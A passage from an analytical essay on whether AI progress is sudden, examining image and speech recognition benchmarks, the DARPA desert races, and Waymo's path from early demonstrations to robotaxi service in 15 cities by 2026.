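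The average of 20 categories hides how uneven the improvement was. These are the scores on the 2010 pictures for the popular hand-designed detector and for R-CNN:

| Category | Hand-designed | R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 17.8 | 70.0 |
| Bird | 13.1 | 53.0 |
| Bicycle | 53.8 | 65.8 |
| Person | 47.7 | 58.1 |
| Car | 49.7 | 60.0 |
| Bottle | 35.5 | 35.9 |

Edge-based methods had worked best on objects with fairly constant outlines, such as cars and bicycles, and worst on animals that bend into many shapes. The gain for road users was 10 to 12 points, about half the average.

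Using a deep network did not guarantee a good result. One rival design, in which a deep network predicted the boxes directly, scored 30.5 on the 2007 pictures, below the old detector. Most entries in ImageNet's 2013 detection contest used convolutional networks, and some did very badly. The winner, with 22.6, relied mainly on hand-designed color features and used a network only to rescore its results. R-CNN later scored 31.4 on the same test. AlexNet had shown that deep networks could label pictures well, but researchers took another year or so to work out how to use them for detection.

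### Recorded telephone calls

Deep networks had already improved speech recognition by the time AlexNet appeared. The best-known test of speech recognition is Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations in which two strangers discuss an assigned topic. Programs are scored by word error rate, which is the number of words they get wrong, leave out or insert, divided by the number of words the speakers said.

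Older speech recognition systems cut a recording into short slices. A statistical model called a Gaussian mixture estimated how well each slice matched each speech sound, a second model found the most plausible sequence of sounds, and a language model favored common word sequences. Engineers refined this arrangement for years, but Soniox's *A brief history of speech recognition* describes error rates on telephone speech as "stubbornly high through the 2000s." Soniox sells speech recognition and gives no yearly figures, so this is weaker evidence of a plateau than Girshick's scores for object detection. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reports that a well-tuned system of the old type still got 27.4% of the words wrong on telephone calls.

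Seide and colleagues at Microsoft then replaced the Gaussian mixture with a deep network and kept the model that handles the sequence of sounds. This cut the error rate by a third, to 18.5%. Both figures are for a simple setup in which the software goes through each recording once and does not adapt to the speaker, but the comparison is fair. An earlier test of this type of network had cut errors by only 16%, so the full gain took more than one experiment to achieve.

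Speech recognition continued to improve at a good pace. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported error rates on Switchboard calls of 5.8% for Microsoft's latest system and 5.9% for professional transcribers. They used different test calls from Seide's team, so part of the drop from 18.5% to 5.8% comes from the change of test.

IBM researchers doubted the human figure and ran their own transcription experiment. According to Speech Technology's *IBM Speech Recognition Nears Human Rate*, they put the human error rate at 5.1%, while IBM's system had reached 5.5%, down from 6.9% a year before. By that measure, no system had yet matched people. Microsoft reached 5.1% in August 2017, as eWeek's *Microsoft Speech Recognition Tech Sets New Record* reported. The date when machines matched humans thus depended on how carefully the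 human transcribers had listened, and the new measurement moved it later by most of a year. By the time of *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), a research system had clearly overtaken commercial human transcribers, but commercial speech-recognition products had not.

Microsoft's system did worse on CallHome, a harder set of calls in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. Its error rate was 11.0%, nearly twice its Switchboard figure. IBM's researchers wrote in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that matching humans on CallHome was still "a distant dream," partly because the training data consisted almost entirely of calls like Switchboard's.

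### How many years of progress the jump was worth

AI Impacts, a research project, has tried to measure how abrupt such jumps are. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers choose a measure, collect its history, and decide whether earlier progress looks like a straight line or an exponential curve. They then convert the new gain into years of earlier progress, as with the invented robotaxi company, but subtract the years that passed since the last data point. A gain worth 100 years of earlier progress that took five years is therefore a 95-year discontinuity, and the company's ten-year jump in reliability would count as a nine-year discontinuity.

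AI Impacts, in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, applied the method to the ImageNet contest. The answer depends on how one expresses the error rate, because going from 50% to 49% is presumably easier than going from 2% to 1%. The arithmetic runs as follows:

| How to express the error | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Years of earlier progress | Discontinuity |
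|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | 3 years |
| Logarithm (halvings) | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.1 | 4 years |
| Reciprocal (1 ÷ error) | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6.7 | 6 years |

None of these reaches the ten years that AI Impacts requires to call a discontinuity substantial. The number is surprisingly small for the most famous breakthrough in the field, and I would not rely on it heavily.

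## Google and Waymo, 2009 to 2020: from demonstrations to the first driverless service

Autonomous driving also seemed to improve suddenly seven years before AlexNet, in a pair of races across the Mojave Desert. Google later hired leading engineers from these races to start its self-driving car project.

### The desert races

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted military vehicles that could drive themselves. In 2004 it offered $1 million to the fastest vehicle that could cover 142 miles of desert in under ten hours with nobody on board. Fifteen teams qualified for the race on March 13. Two withdrew, and none of the other 13 finished. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), one vehicle flipped at its first right-angle turn, one got tangled in wire, and one stopped on a steep hill without enough throttle to climb it. Four never left the start area. Carnegie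 Mellon's Sandstorm went farthest, 7.4 miles, before it misjudged a switchback by six inches and got stuck, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *No team finishes DARPA's Grand Challenge, but look how far they've come*.

DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race on October 8, 2005, over 132 miles. Five of the 23 starters finished. Stanford's car, Stanley, won at an average of 19.1 mph, and DARPA counted four finishers within the ten-hour limit. The fifth was TerraMax, a heavy truck that averaged 10.2 mph. DARPA (2006) gives the distance each vehicle covered, and ten of the teams that started both races compare like this:

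| Team | Miles in 2004 | Miles in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Red Team (Carnegie Mellon) | 7.4 | 132 |
| TerraMax | 1.2 | 132 |
| ENSCO | 0.2 | 81 |
| Axion Racing | 0 | 66 |
| Virginia Tech | 0 | 44 |
| Digital Auto Drive | 6.0 | 26 |
| Golem Group | 5.2 | 22 |
| CajunBot | 0 | 17 |
| CIMAR | 0.45 | 14 |
| Caltech | 1.3 | 8 |

The 13 vehicles that started the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge covered 29 miles between them, or one failure every 2.2 miles. In 2005 the field covered 1,112 miles with 18 failures, or one every 62 miles. The average distance per failure grew about 27-fold, or almost five doublings, in 19 months. By comparison, AlexNet cut the error rate in image recognition by a little over a third in a year.

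Some of this gain came from the route. In 2004 the mountains began within a few miles of the start, and three of the four best vehicles got stuck there. The 2005 route opened on a dry lake bed and had its narrow mountain pass at the end, so a mediocre vehicle could cover many more miles before reaching terrain as hard. The qualifying rounds suggest a smaller improvement. In 2004, 8 of 21 teams completed a 1.4-mile course, while in 2005, 23 of 43 teams completed a 2.5-mile course at least once. The 2005 qualifying course was also harder, with a tunnel that blocked satellite positioning.

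Still, all ten teams in the table went farther the second time, most of them much farther. They had 19 more months to fix brakes, throttles and software that had failed in ordinary ways. DARPA also received 195 applications, up from 106, and inspected 118 vehicles before choosing the semifinalists.

A single new method is a less likely cause. Stanford relied heavily on machine learning, but Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles ran different software and finished less than half an hour behind. A team from Louisiana that had not started in the 2004 race also finished within the time limit. Because several different designs succeeded at once, known techniques were probably enough, and nobody had put them together properly before the first race. The vehicles' ability improved suddenly, but mostly because of effort and design. There was only one earlier race, so nobody can express this improvement in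 years of earlier progress.

Carnegie Mellon won the third race, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, which moved from the desert to a city setting and had vehicles carry out simulated military supply missions.

### Google's demonstrations

Google's project began in early 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, notes that Google also recruited Chris Urmson, a leader of the Carnegie Mellon team, and Anthony Levandowski, who had tried to enter a motorcycle in the desert race and later built a self-driving Prius.

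Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, set the engineers a test of ten difficult 100-mile routes in California, each to be driven without a human taking over. The team completed its first route in December 2009 and its last in mid-2010, according to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020). The routes included roads around the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Lake Tahoe. By October 2010 the cars had driven 140,000 miles, and their only accident had occurred when one was rear-ended while stopped at a traffic light. Robohub's *Google' self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010) reported that Thrun thought deployment was more than eight years away, which turned out to be about right.

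A 100-mile run without human help is weaker evidence of reliability if the team can make many attempts. A car that needs help every 50 miles on average will complete 100 miles unaided about once in seven attempts. If the engineers could repeat each route until the car finished it unaided, such a car could have passed all ten tests in about 70 attempts.

Karpathy told Patel that the first self-driving demonstrations date from the 1980s, and mentioned a truck that Carnegie Mellon had driving itself in 1986. In the 1990s a Carnegie Mellon team crossed the United States in a car that steered itself for 98.2% of the way, leaving about 50 of the roughly 2,800 miles to a human. Scientific American's *Hands-Off Training* quotes the roboticist John Leonard as saying that the remaining 1.8% was still a key challenge more than 15 years later.

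Karpathy took his perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, four years after Google's cars had become capable of drives several times as long. He told Patel he had thought the technology was very close, "and then it still took a long time." At the time of the ride, the project's engineers did not yet trust the cars to drive alone in traffic.

They first did so in 2015. Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, had ridden in one of the project's cars in 2012 with a test driver and a police escort, and in another in 2014 in a closed parking lot. In the fall of 2015 he rode alone through ordinary traffic in Austin, Texas, in a Firefly, a small prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. The car handled four-way stops, a school bus, a pedestrian with a stroller, and left turns across oncoming traffic. The engineer who had invited him watched from the sidewalk and later described the ride in Waymo's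 *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016).

Mahan's ride was driverless by any definition, but Google could choose the street, the weather and the hour. For the next two years its cars went back to driving with test drivers, covering another million miles in the first year or so.

### From driverless tests to a public service

Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. In November 2017 it began testing some of its cars with nobody in the driver's seat on public roads around Chandler, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix. Waymo (2017) said it would invite members of the public to ride in these cars "over the next few months."

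On May 31, 2018, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 Pacifica minivans for its driverless fleet. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) recalled being excited by the news because he believed the technology was on the verge of large-scale commercialization. Two years later, Waymo's whole fleet numbered about 600 vehicles, or 1% of that maximum.

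Waymo launched a paid ride service, Waymo One, in the Phoenix suburbs in December 2018. The cars still had safety drivers, so the service cost more to run than a taxi service. Waymo opened its driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, almost three years after saying it would do so within a few months.

The 2018 launch changed who could pay for a ride, and the 2020 launch changed who could ride without an employee in the car. Neither marked a jump in what the software could do. By 2020, Waymo had already been running cars in the same area with no one in the driver's seat for three years. Over those years, it became more confident in the cars and trusted them on more streets.

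### Eleven years of disengagement reports

The only yearly measure of Waymo's driving that runs through most of this history is its disengagement rate in California. These are the figures from eight of Waymo's eleven reports, the first of which came from Google:

| Reporting year | Test miles in California | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.4 million | 341 | about 1,200 |
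| 2016 | 0.6 million | 124 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 0.4 million | 63 | 5,596 |
| 2018 | 1.2 million | about 110 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | 1.4 million | about 110 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | 0.6 million | 21 | about 30,000 |
| 2021 | 2.3 million | 292 | about 7,900 |
| 2025 | 3.3 million | 174 | 19,234 |

The cars drove about 16 times as far per disengagement in 2025 as in 2015, which is four doublings in ten years. Two of them came in the first year. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* reported that disengagements fell from 341 to 124 that year, although the cars drove farther. From 2016 on, each doubling took nearly five years.

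The series also appears to plateau from 2016 to 2017, then doubles in 2018, spikes in 2020 and falls sharply in 2021. A count of 63 events determines the underlying rate only to within about 25%, so the true change from 2016 to 2017, measured as a 9% gain, might have been a larger gain or a loss. Chance could also have produced the 20% gain from 2018 to 2019, but the doubling in 2018 and the fall in 2021 are too large to be explained by chance alone.

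The drop in miles per disengagement in 2021 probably had little to do with worse software. Hawkins, reporting on that year's figures for The Verge, linked it to the introduction of a new vehicle. The previous year's record needs equal caution. Waymo stopped its test cars in the spring of 2020 because of the pandemic, and its California mileage fell from over 1.4 million to just under 629,000, according to Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. With only 21 disengagements, the true rate could have been between about 20,000 and 48,000 miles per disengagement, and lockdowns had also changed the traffic.

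The cars also drove different roads from year to year. In 2017 Waymo moved much of its testing to Phoenix. The Robot Report noted that Waymo's mileage in California fell by almost half while its total mileage doubled to nearly two million. In 2018 California accounted for about a fifth of the miles Waymo drove. The driverless tests therefore began in a place the series does not cover, in a year when the series barely changed.

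The purpose of the driving changed too. Waymo (2019) took the doubling of its miles per disengagement in 2018 as a sign that its cars were getting better at handling unusual situations. But it also said it deliberately tested in difficult places, where disengagements were "actually a good thing" because each one exposed a problem to fix. A company's disengagement rate can therefore worsen while its cars improve, if it keeps moving to harder streets.

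Each company also decides for itself which disengagements to report, according to The Robot Report's account of the 2023 figures. Even Waymo and the regulator described the rule differently. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) counted every time a car left automated mode, and said California's definition was narrower and covered only certain safety-relevant events. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 rules described the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. An outsider can therefore learn very little from a difference of 20% or even 50% between two companies' figures.

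*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considered the same data as possible evidence for a safety argument. The best rate any company achieved fell from 195 disengagements per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019, while American cars as a whole had an estimated 4.7 crashes per million miles. These figures do not show that the cars were 16 times as dangerous as human drivers, because a disengagement is not a crash. The published data also do not show what caused each disengagement, so nobody outside the company could say how many would otherwise have ended in a collision.

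Disengagements also stop being a useful measure once a car is driverless, because there is no driver to take over. Juliussen (2024), in *California DMV Disengagement Report 2023*, points out that driverless cars have few reported disengagements, and only for hardware or software problems. The reports also left out commercial service, so the 2025 report covers 3.3 million test miles (Consumer Watchdog, *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*), fewer than the cars now drive in California in two weeks.

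By early 2020, the companies that filed the reports were questioning their value, Claims Journal reported. When California dropped the reports, the DMV said they had not provided "meaningful safety insights." One replacement is a count of hard braking. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) defines this as slowing by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph) at more than 5 meters per second squared, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. A sensor can record that without anyone deciding whether the event mattered, but this measure will also need interpretation because a car can brake hard for good reasons.

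The old series is weak evidence on whether progress was sudden. It fits a general improvement and rules out a complete standstill between 2015 and 2025. It cannot show whether the improvement was smooth, because the roads, vehicles and definitions changed as much as the figures did.

### Between the demonstration and the service

Karpathy calls the distance between a working demonstration and a product the "demo-to-product gap." He thinks it is widest where failure has serious consequences, as in driving. A good demonstration needs only the first of the "nines" of reliability, and he thinks each nine takes the same amount of work. He told Patel that the team at Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. That would cut the failure rate 100-fold to 1,000-fold, or halve it every six to nine months.

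Waymo's California figures improved far more slowly than that. Karpathy was guessing at the number of nines, and he said in the same interview that he knew nothing about the specifics of Waymo. Tesla's system may also have started with common faults that engineers could find and fix quickly. His explanation fits the general pattern, but it would fit almost any long delay. Checking whether each nine took the same time would require Waymo's internal failure rates.

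The work took years largely because of rare events. Engineers can only fix problems they know about, and for a long time Google's cars did not drive enough to encounter many rare ones. The fleet had covered 140,000 miles by October 2010 and two million by October 2016, according to Fortune (2016). Something that happens once in a million miles would have come up about twice in those seven years. In 2018 alone Waymo drove six million miles, more than in its entire previous history, and the same event would have come up about six times. The project therefore had its best demonstrations early, before its cars had encountered most of these rare events.

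Simulation let the engineers run the software through these events more often. The software drove three million simulated miles a day in 2016 and more than ten million a day a year later. By November 2017, Waymo had also staged more than 20,000 tests of particular scenarios, many of them rare or unusual, on a private track. But someone had to know of or imagine a scenario before staging it, as with the traffic cone on the hood.

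The other large task was validation, or gathering enough evidence that the car is safe. Waymo had driven 3.5 million miles on public roads when it began testing without a driver. Even with no injuries, that would have fallen short of the 3.9 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's test for injuries requires. Those miles were also weaker evidence because Waymo had driven them over eight years, while its software was changing and drivers on board could prevent the worst mistakes. Waymo also had to rely on other evidence, and on backup systems for steering, braking, computing and power that could bring the car to a safe stop if the main ones failed.

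After each takeover by a safety driver, Waymo's engineers replayed the situation in simulation as if the driver had done nothing, and checked whether the car would have touched anyone or anything. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, published soon after the public opening in 2020, applies this method to 6.1 million miles in the area where the driverless cars ran, and counts the simulated contacts along with the real ones. This is a much better measure than counting disengagements, because unnecessary takeovers don't add to the total. But it depends on correctly guessing what the other driver or pedestrian would have done.

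Regulators require much less than statistical proof. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the rules that the state adopted in 2026 require a company to complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and then 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service with ordinary cars. Driving 50,000 miles without a failure shows only that the car probably goes more than about 17,000 miles between failures. Companies must therefore also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The decision to remove the driver still depends largely on the company's own judgment and how much risk it will accept.

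On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, next to Chandler. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber suspended its road tests after the crash.

The evidence that Uber's crash delayed Waymo is circumstantial, although the crash is often used to help explain Waymo's slowness after 2018 and could understandably make a company hesitate to remove drivers. Waymo made its minivan announcement ten weeks after Herzberg's death, so it did not immediately become cautious about its public plans. The service it opened that December had safety drivers, which may reflect new caution, but a simpler explanation is that the cars were not yet reliable enough across the whole area.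 The crash also gave Waymo an argument for removing drivers, because it happened with a human on board whose job was to prevent it.

Patel offered Karpathy another explanation for the lost decade, suggesting that much of it went into building reliable perception and enough common sense to cope with something slightly unfamiliar, such as a person waving cars down a road. In his view, large general models now supply much of this, so a developer starting today might cross the gap faster. Karpathy was not convinced that these abilities come ready-made, since the models still make plenty of mistakes and have weaknesses. Waymo's early history can't settle the disagreement, because the company had taken the driver out near Phoenix by 2017, before such models existed, and had to build its own perception.

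## Waymo, 2021 to 2026: from one suburb to more than a dozen cities

At the end of 2020, Waymo offered driverless rides to the public only in the Phoenix suburbs. By November 2026, it offered them in 15 cities.

### San Francisco and the cities after it

Waymo chose San Francisco for its second service. In August 2021 it began giving selected residents rides with a safety driver in the car, and in March 2022 it began giving its employees rides without one. It then made little visible progress for more than a year. In January 2023, The Verge reported that Waymo could charge for rides only if a safety driver was on board. Its driverless rides were free, and only employees and their friends could take them.

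Two state agencies license robotaxis in California. The DMV decides where a car may drive without a human driver, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. On August 10, 2023, the CPUC voted to let Waymo and its rival Cruise sell driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Cruise lost its permits that autumn, so nearly all of the growth in California's robotaxi service since then has been Waymo's. Waymo kept a waiting list in San Francisco until June 2024, when it let anyone with the app hail a car.

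Los Angeles followed the same pattern more quickly. The CPUC extended Waymo's permission there in March 2024, Waymo admitted riders in batches, and in November it opened the service to everyone. Waymo expanded to Austin in March 2025 and Atlanta in June. Riders in both cities hail the cars through Uber.

Waymo opened in more cities in 2026 than in all earlier years combined. The table gives the month when the public could first take driverless rides in each city, and Bloomberg's September 2026 figures for cars and territory. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces those figures, which Bloomberg published before the Las Vegas launch.

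| City | Public driverless service began | Cars | Square miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | October 2020 | over 500 | 350 |
| San Francisco | August 2023 | over 1,200 | over 330 |
| Los Angeles | spring 2024 | over 900 | over 120 |
| Austin | March 2025 | over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | June 2025 | over 200 | over 100 |
| Miami | January 2026 | over 200 | 100 |
| Dallas | February 2026 | 100 | 50 |
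| Houston | February 2026 | over 50 | 50 |
| Orlando | February 2026 | over 50 | 60 |
| San Antonio | February 2026 | dozens | over 60 |
| Nashville | April 2026 | over 100 | 60 |
| Denver | September 2026 | dozens | 60 |
| San Diego | September 2026 | dozens | 50 |
| Tampa | September 2026 | dozens | 50 |
| Las Vegas | September 2026 | – | 24 |

News reports of November 17, 2026 give different counts of Waymo's cities. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California*, counted 13 operating areas, while Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, counted 15 cities. The launches add up to 15. Quartz (2026) named 11 cities in July, Waymo added three on September 1 (*Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026), and Las Vegas followed on September 14. The lower count may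 leave out Denver and Las Vegas, where Waymo had not yet announced that everyone could ride. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, counted 16 by listing San José separately from San Francisco.

In May 2026, Waymo paused service in Atlanta and San Antonio and recalled its software after its cars repeatedly drove into flooded streets, according to daily.dev. It later resumed service in San Antonio, and in October it let anyone there hail a ride.

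### Counting the rides

California is the best place to follow the growth, because the CPUC makes companies report every month's trips. Other states publish nothing comparable, and the only national figures are the round numbers that Waymo and its parent company, Alphabet, choose to announce. But Waymo has claimed confidentiality for parts of its California reports, and in January 2023 it had to correct some that left out trips by its employees' guests, as CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* records.

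The table below converts the California monthly totals into weekly averages. The totals up to March 2025 come from *Visualizing Waymo's Rise In Ridership*, the May 2025 total from CleanTechnica's *Waymo at Nearly 1 Million Paid Trips a Month in California* (2025), and the later ones from articles by Donnelly and Hubbard. The national figures come from Waymo or Alphabet, and most are minimums ("more than").

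| Month | California, paid rides per week | United States, paid rides per week |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 2,900 | – |
| December 2023 | 16,000 | – |
| May 2024 | 32,000 | 50,000 |
| August 2024 | 71,000 | 100,000 |
| March 2025 | 160,000 | – |
| April 2025 | – | 250,000 |
| May 2025 | 198,000 | – |
| September 2025 | 233,000 | – |
| January 2026 | – | 450,000 |
| March 2026 | – | 500,000 |
| April 2026 | 330,000 | – |
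| June 2026 | 315,000 | – |
| September 2026 | 357,000 | – |
| November 2026 | – | over 500,000 |

Waymo's national ridership figures are imprecise. In January 2026 the company told the CPUC that it was giving more than 450,000 paid rides a week, and about a week later Alphabet put the number at "more than 400,000". Both can be true, but a growth rate calculated from Alphabet's figure would be too low.

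If rides grow by a factor g over m months, they double every m / log2(g) months. For example, rides in California grew by a factor of 1.5 between September 2025 and September 2026, which means a doubling time of 12 / 0.585, or about 20 months. The same sum for the earlier periods gives very different answers:

| Period | California rides per month | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to December 2023 | 12,800 to 72,600 | 5.7× | 1.6 months |
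| December 2023 to April 2024 | 72,600 to 92,000 | 1.3× | 12 months |
| April to August 2024 | 92,000 to 312,000 | 3.4× | 2.3 months |
| August 2024 to September 2025 | 312,000 to 1.0 million | 3.2× | 8 months |
| September 2025 to September 2026 | 1.0 million to 1.5 million | 1.5× | 20 months |

On a chart with a linear scale, monthly rides look nearly flat until the spring of 2024, when they were only 6% of their September 2026 level. They then climb steeply, rising by about 650,000 in the year to September 2025 and about 500,000 in the year after. Our World in Data, which charts passenger miles, says growth "has taken off" since mid-2024.

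On a logarithmic chart, the whole rise is nearly seven doublings. Two and a half of them come in the first four months, when the rise is still too small to see on an ordinary chart. The line then almost levels off, jumps by 1.8 doublings in the summer of 2024, and gains 1.7 over the following 13 months and only 0.6 over the last 12. The logarithmic chart therefore shows rapid growth starting with the CPUC's vote, one pause, and a slowdown that began two years ago. On an ordinary chart, the breakthrough appears to come in the summer of 2024, and the boom appears to be still under way.

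National ridership growth slowed in the same way. Weekly rides doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 in about three months in 2024. They reached 250,000 eight months later, a doubling time of six months, and then took 11 months to double again to 500,000 in March 2026.

### The slower growth of 2026

In October 2025 Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company would be giving a million rides a week by the end of 2026 (Korosec, 2025, *Waymo's robotaxi expansion accelerates with 3 new cities*). This looked plausible at the time. Waymo gave more than 14 million rides in 2025, over three times as many as in 2024 (Waymo, 2025), and in February 2026 it said it was still on track (Waymo, 2026). But it was giving 500,000 rides a week in March, so it had to double that in nine months, less time than the previous doubling took.

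Growth stalled instead. In California, weekly rides peaked at 330,400 in April, fell to about 315,000 in June and averaged around 288,000 in July and August. September set a monthly record of 1,528,823 rides, but that is only 8% more per week than the April peak. Total rides in the third quarter were 3% below the second. Hubbard points out that the dip matches the period when Waymo kept its cars off freeways, from May until the end of July.

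Waymo's California cars drove 18% more miles in the third quarter than in the second, even though they gave fewer rides. The average ride grew from 3.93 to 4.25 miles, so miles with a rider rose by about 5%. Most of the increase came from miles without a rider, which rose from 41.1% to 47.9% of the total.

This undid a good deal of earlier progress. The empty share had fallen from 51.5% in January 2024 to 44.3% in September 2025, according to The Overhead Wire's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo’s Deadheading and Utilization*. Empty miles wear out the car, use electricity and take up remote staff's time without earning a fare. The cars stopped for remote assistance 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, so the number of stops grew with the mileage, from about 138,000 to about 162,000. In the third quarter, there were roughly four stops for every 100 rides.

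The rate of remote assistance should fall if the software needs less help on the same streets, but the cars may have spent more of their time in unfamiliar places, so an unchanged rate does not rule out improvement. Two quarters are also too few to establish a trend.

Nobody outside Waymo knows its current national ride total. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, mentioned Waymo's new vehicle but gave no ride count, and Alphabet omitted the count again in October. On November 17 a Waymo spokesperson told reporters that the company was serving more than half a million trips a week on surface streets, the same figure it had announced in March.

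Waymo probably gave between about 540,000 and 645,000 rides a week nationwide in September 2026, based on two rough calculations. The lower figure assumes that California still accounted for about two thirds of rides, as it did in the spring. It is probably too low because new cities raise the share of rides outside California. The higher figure assumes that all 3,800 cars nationwide were as busy as California's 2,100 or so, which gave about 170 rides each per week. It is probably too high because new cities start with fewer riders per car. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates a similar range of 550,000 to 700,000 from the growth of the fleet and its mileage.

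Herger's estimate is far higher, at about 4 million rides a month, or over 900,000 a week, which would put the target within reach, but it overstates the number of rides per car. He attributed 1.4 million monthly rides to the 1,200 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area and applied that ratio to the whole fleet. The CPUC's data give about 1.4 million for all of California, including the 900 or more cars in Los Angeles. Correcting for this lowers the estimate to about 2.5 million a month, or a little under 600,000 a week.

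Waymo will almost certainly miss its target of one million. FutureSearch gives a one-in-ten chance that the next figure Alphabet reports, in early 2027, will exceed 880,000. Its reasons include November's freeway ban, two recalls that covered 4,488 vehicles, and Bay Area storms that shut the service for two days.

### Better driving

Waymo's rides in California grew about 120-fold in three years. Better driving does not seem to have caused this directly, because in the public data the cars' failure rate did not change at roughly the same times as ridership. In the last quarter of 2025, ride requests rose by 40% while collisions per 100,000 trips went up slightly, from 6.2 to 7.1, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. In the third quarter of 2026, collisions became rarer while rides declined. Collision counts are a rough measure, but they show that collision rates and ridership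 do not follow each other from quarter to quarter. Rides also grew 3.4-fold between April and August 2024, and the software is unlikely to have improved that much in the same period.

Better driving can still have made the growth possible, by making the cars good enough to release in one place after another. The best evidence for this is how long Waymo took in each city to get from its first driverless cars to a service that anyone could use:

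| City | First driverless cars | Open to everyone | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix suburbs | November 2017 | October 2020 | 35 |
| San Francisco | March 2022 | June 2024 | 27 |
| Austin | March 2024 | March 2025 | 12 |
| Dallas | late 2025 | August 2026 | about 8 |
| San Diego and Tampa | July 2026 | October 2026 | 3 |

The drop in the wait from 35 months to three is what one would expect if most of what the software learns in one city carries over to the next. Waymo gives the same explanation. InsideEVs reported in 2025 that the company, after operating in more than five large cities and testing in others, said it had a driver that could expand to new ones.

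The table exaggerates the improvement, though, because it starts when the safety driver leaves, and much of the work comes earlier. Waymo had tested in Las Vegas over several years before it launched there, according to Future Transport-News. The San Francisco wait also includes 17 months before the CPUC's vote, when Waymo could not have opened a paid driverless service however good its cars were. The latest cities began with dozens of cars on about 50 square miles. A company takes less risk with 50 cars than with 1,000, so it can reasonably start sooner with the same software. The flooded streets in San Antonio suggest that the cars still met unexpected conditions in some of the newer cities after public rides began.

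### Permission

The August 2023 vote is the clearest case of a permit causing a sudden jump in ridership. California rides rose from about 12,800 that month to 56,499 in October, though Waymo's cars were presumably about as good in October as in July. No service could have sold those rides before the vote, however reliable its cars were.

Regulatory permission explains little of the ride growth that followed. Waymo's rights in San Francisco stayed the same from October 2023 to April 2024, and its rides grew only gradually. Rides then rose sharply in May and June, after the CPUC's approval for Los Angeles in March and around the time Waymo chose to end its San Francisco waiting list. The Verge's *Waymo hits 100K* links the doubling to 100,000 rides a week to the end of the waiting list and a larger service area in the city.

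Permits have often not led to rides for the public. The DMV had allowed Waymo to test without a driver in a few Silicon Valley towns since October 2018, but more than four years later its driverless rides in San Francisco were still only for staff and their friends. In 2026 the gap between where Waymo was allowed to operate and where it did became much wider. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* puts the territory Waymo gained in August at about 40,000 square miles, with 25 million residents. Waymo's service areas around San Francisco and Los Angeles together covered about 450 square miles, or roughly 1% of that. According to a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *Waymo自駕計程車駛入拉斯維加斯 成美國第15座營運城市* (2026), Nevada set a limit of 1,000 Waymo cars in the Las Vegas area. Waymo opened there with a service area of 24 square miles.

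San Diego is a possible exception. The DMV approved the larger California area in November 2025, and Waymo applied to the CPUC in January 2026. In May it added a filing about keeping unaccompanied minors out of its cars and protecting riders when service breaks down. The CPUC approved the plan on August 14, and Waymo took its first San Diego riders 18 days later. The short gap suggests that the cars were ready before the approval. But Denver and Tampa, which needed no approval from California, opened to riders on the same day. Waymo may have held them back to launch all three together, or its own preparations may have set the date in all three cities.

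Rules affect which cities Waymo serves first. In some places Waymo can go from mapping the streets to paid rides within months, but progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis, according to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*. That helps explain why Texas and Florida account for seven of the 15 cities.

### Cars and money

Alphabet announced in July 2024 that it would invest another $5 billion in Waymo, and in February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. The July 2024 investment did not start that year's growth, since rides had begun to climb steeply in May, but it could well have paid for the growth of 2025.

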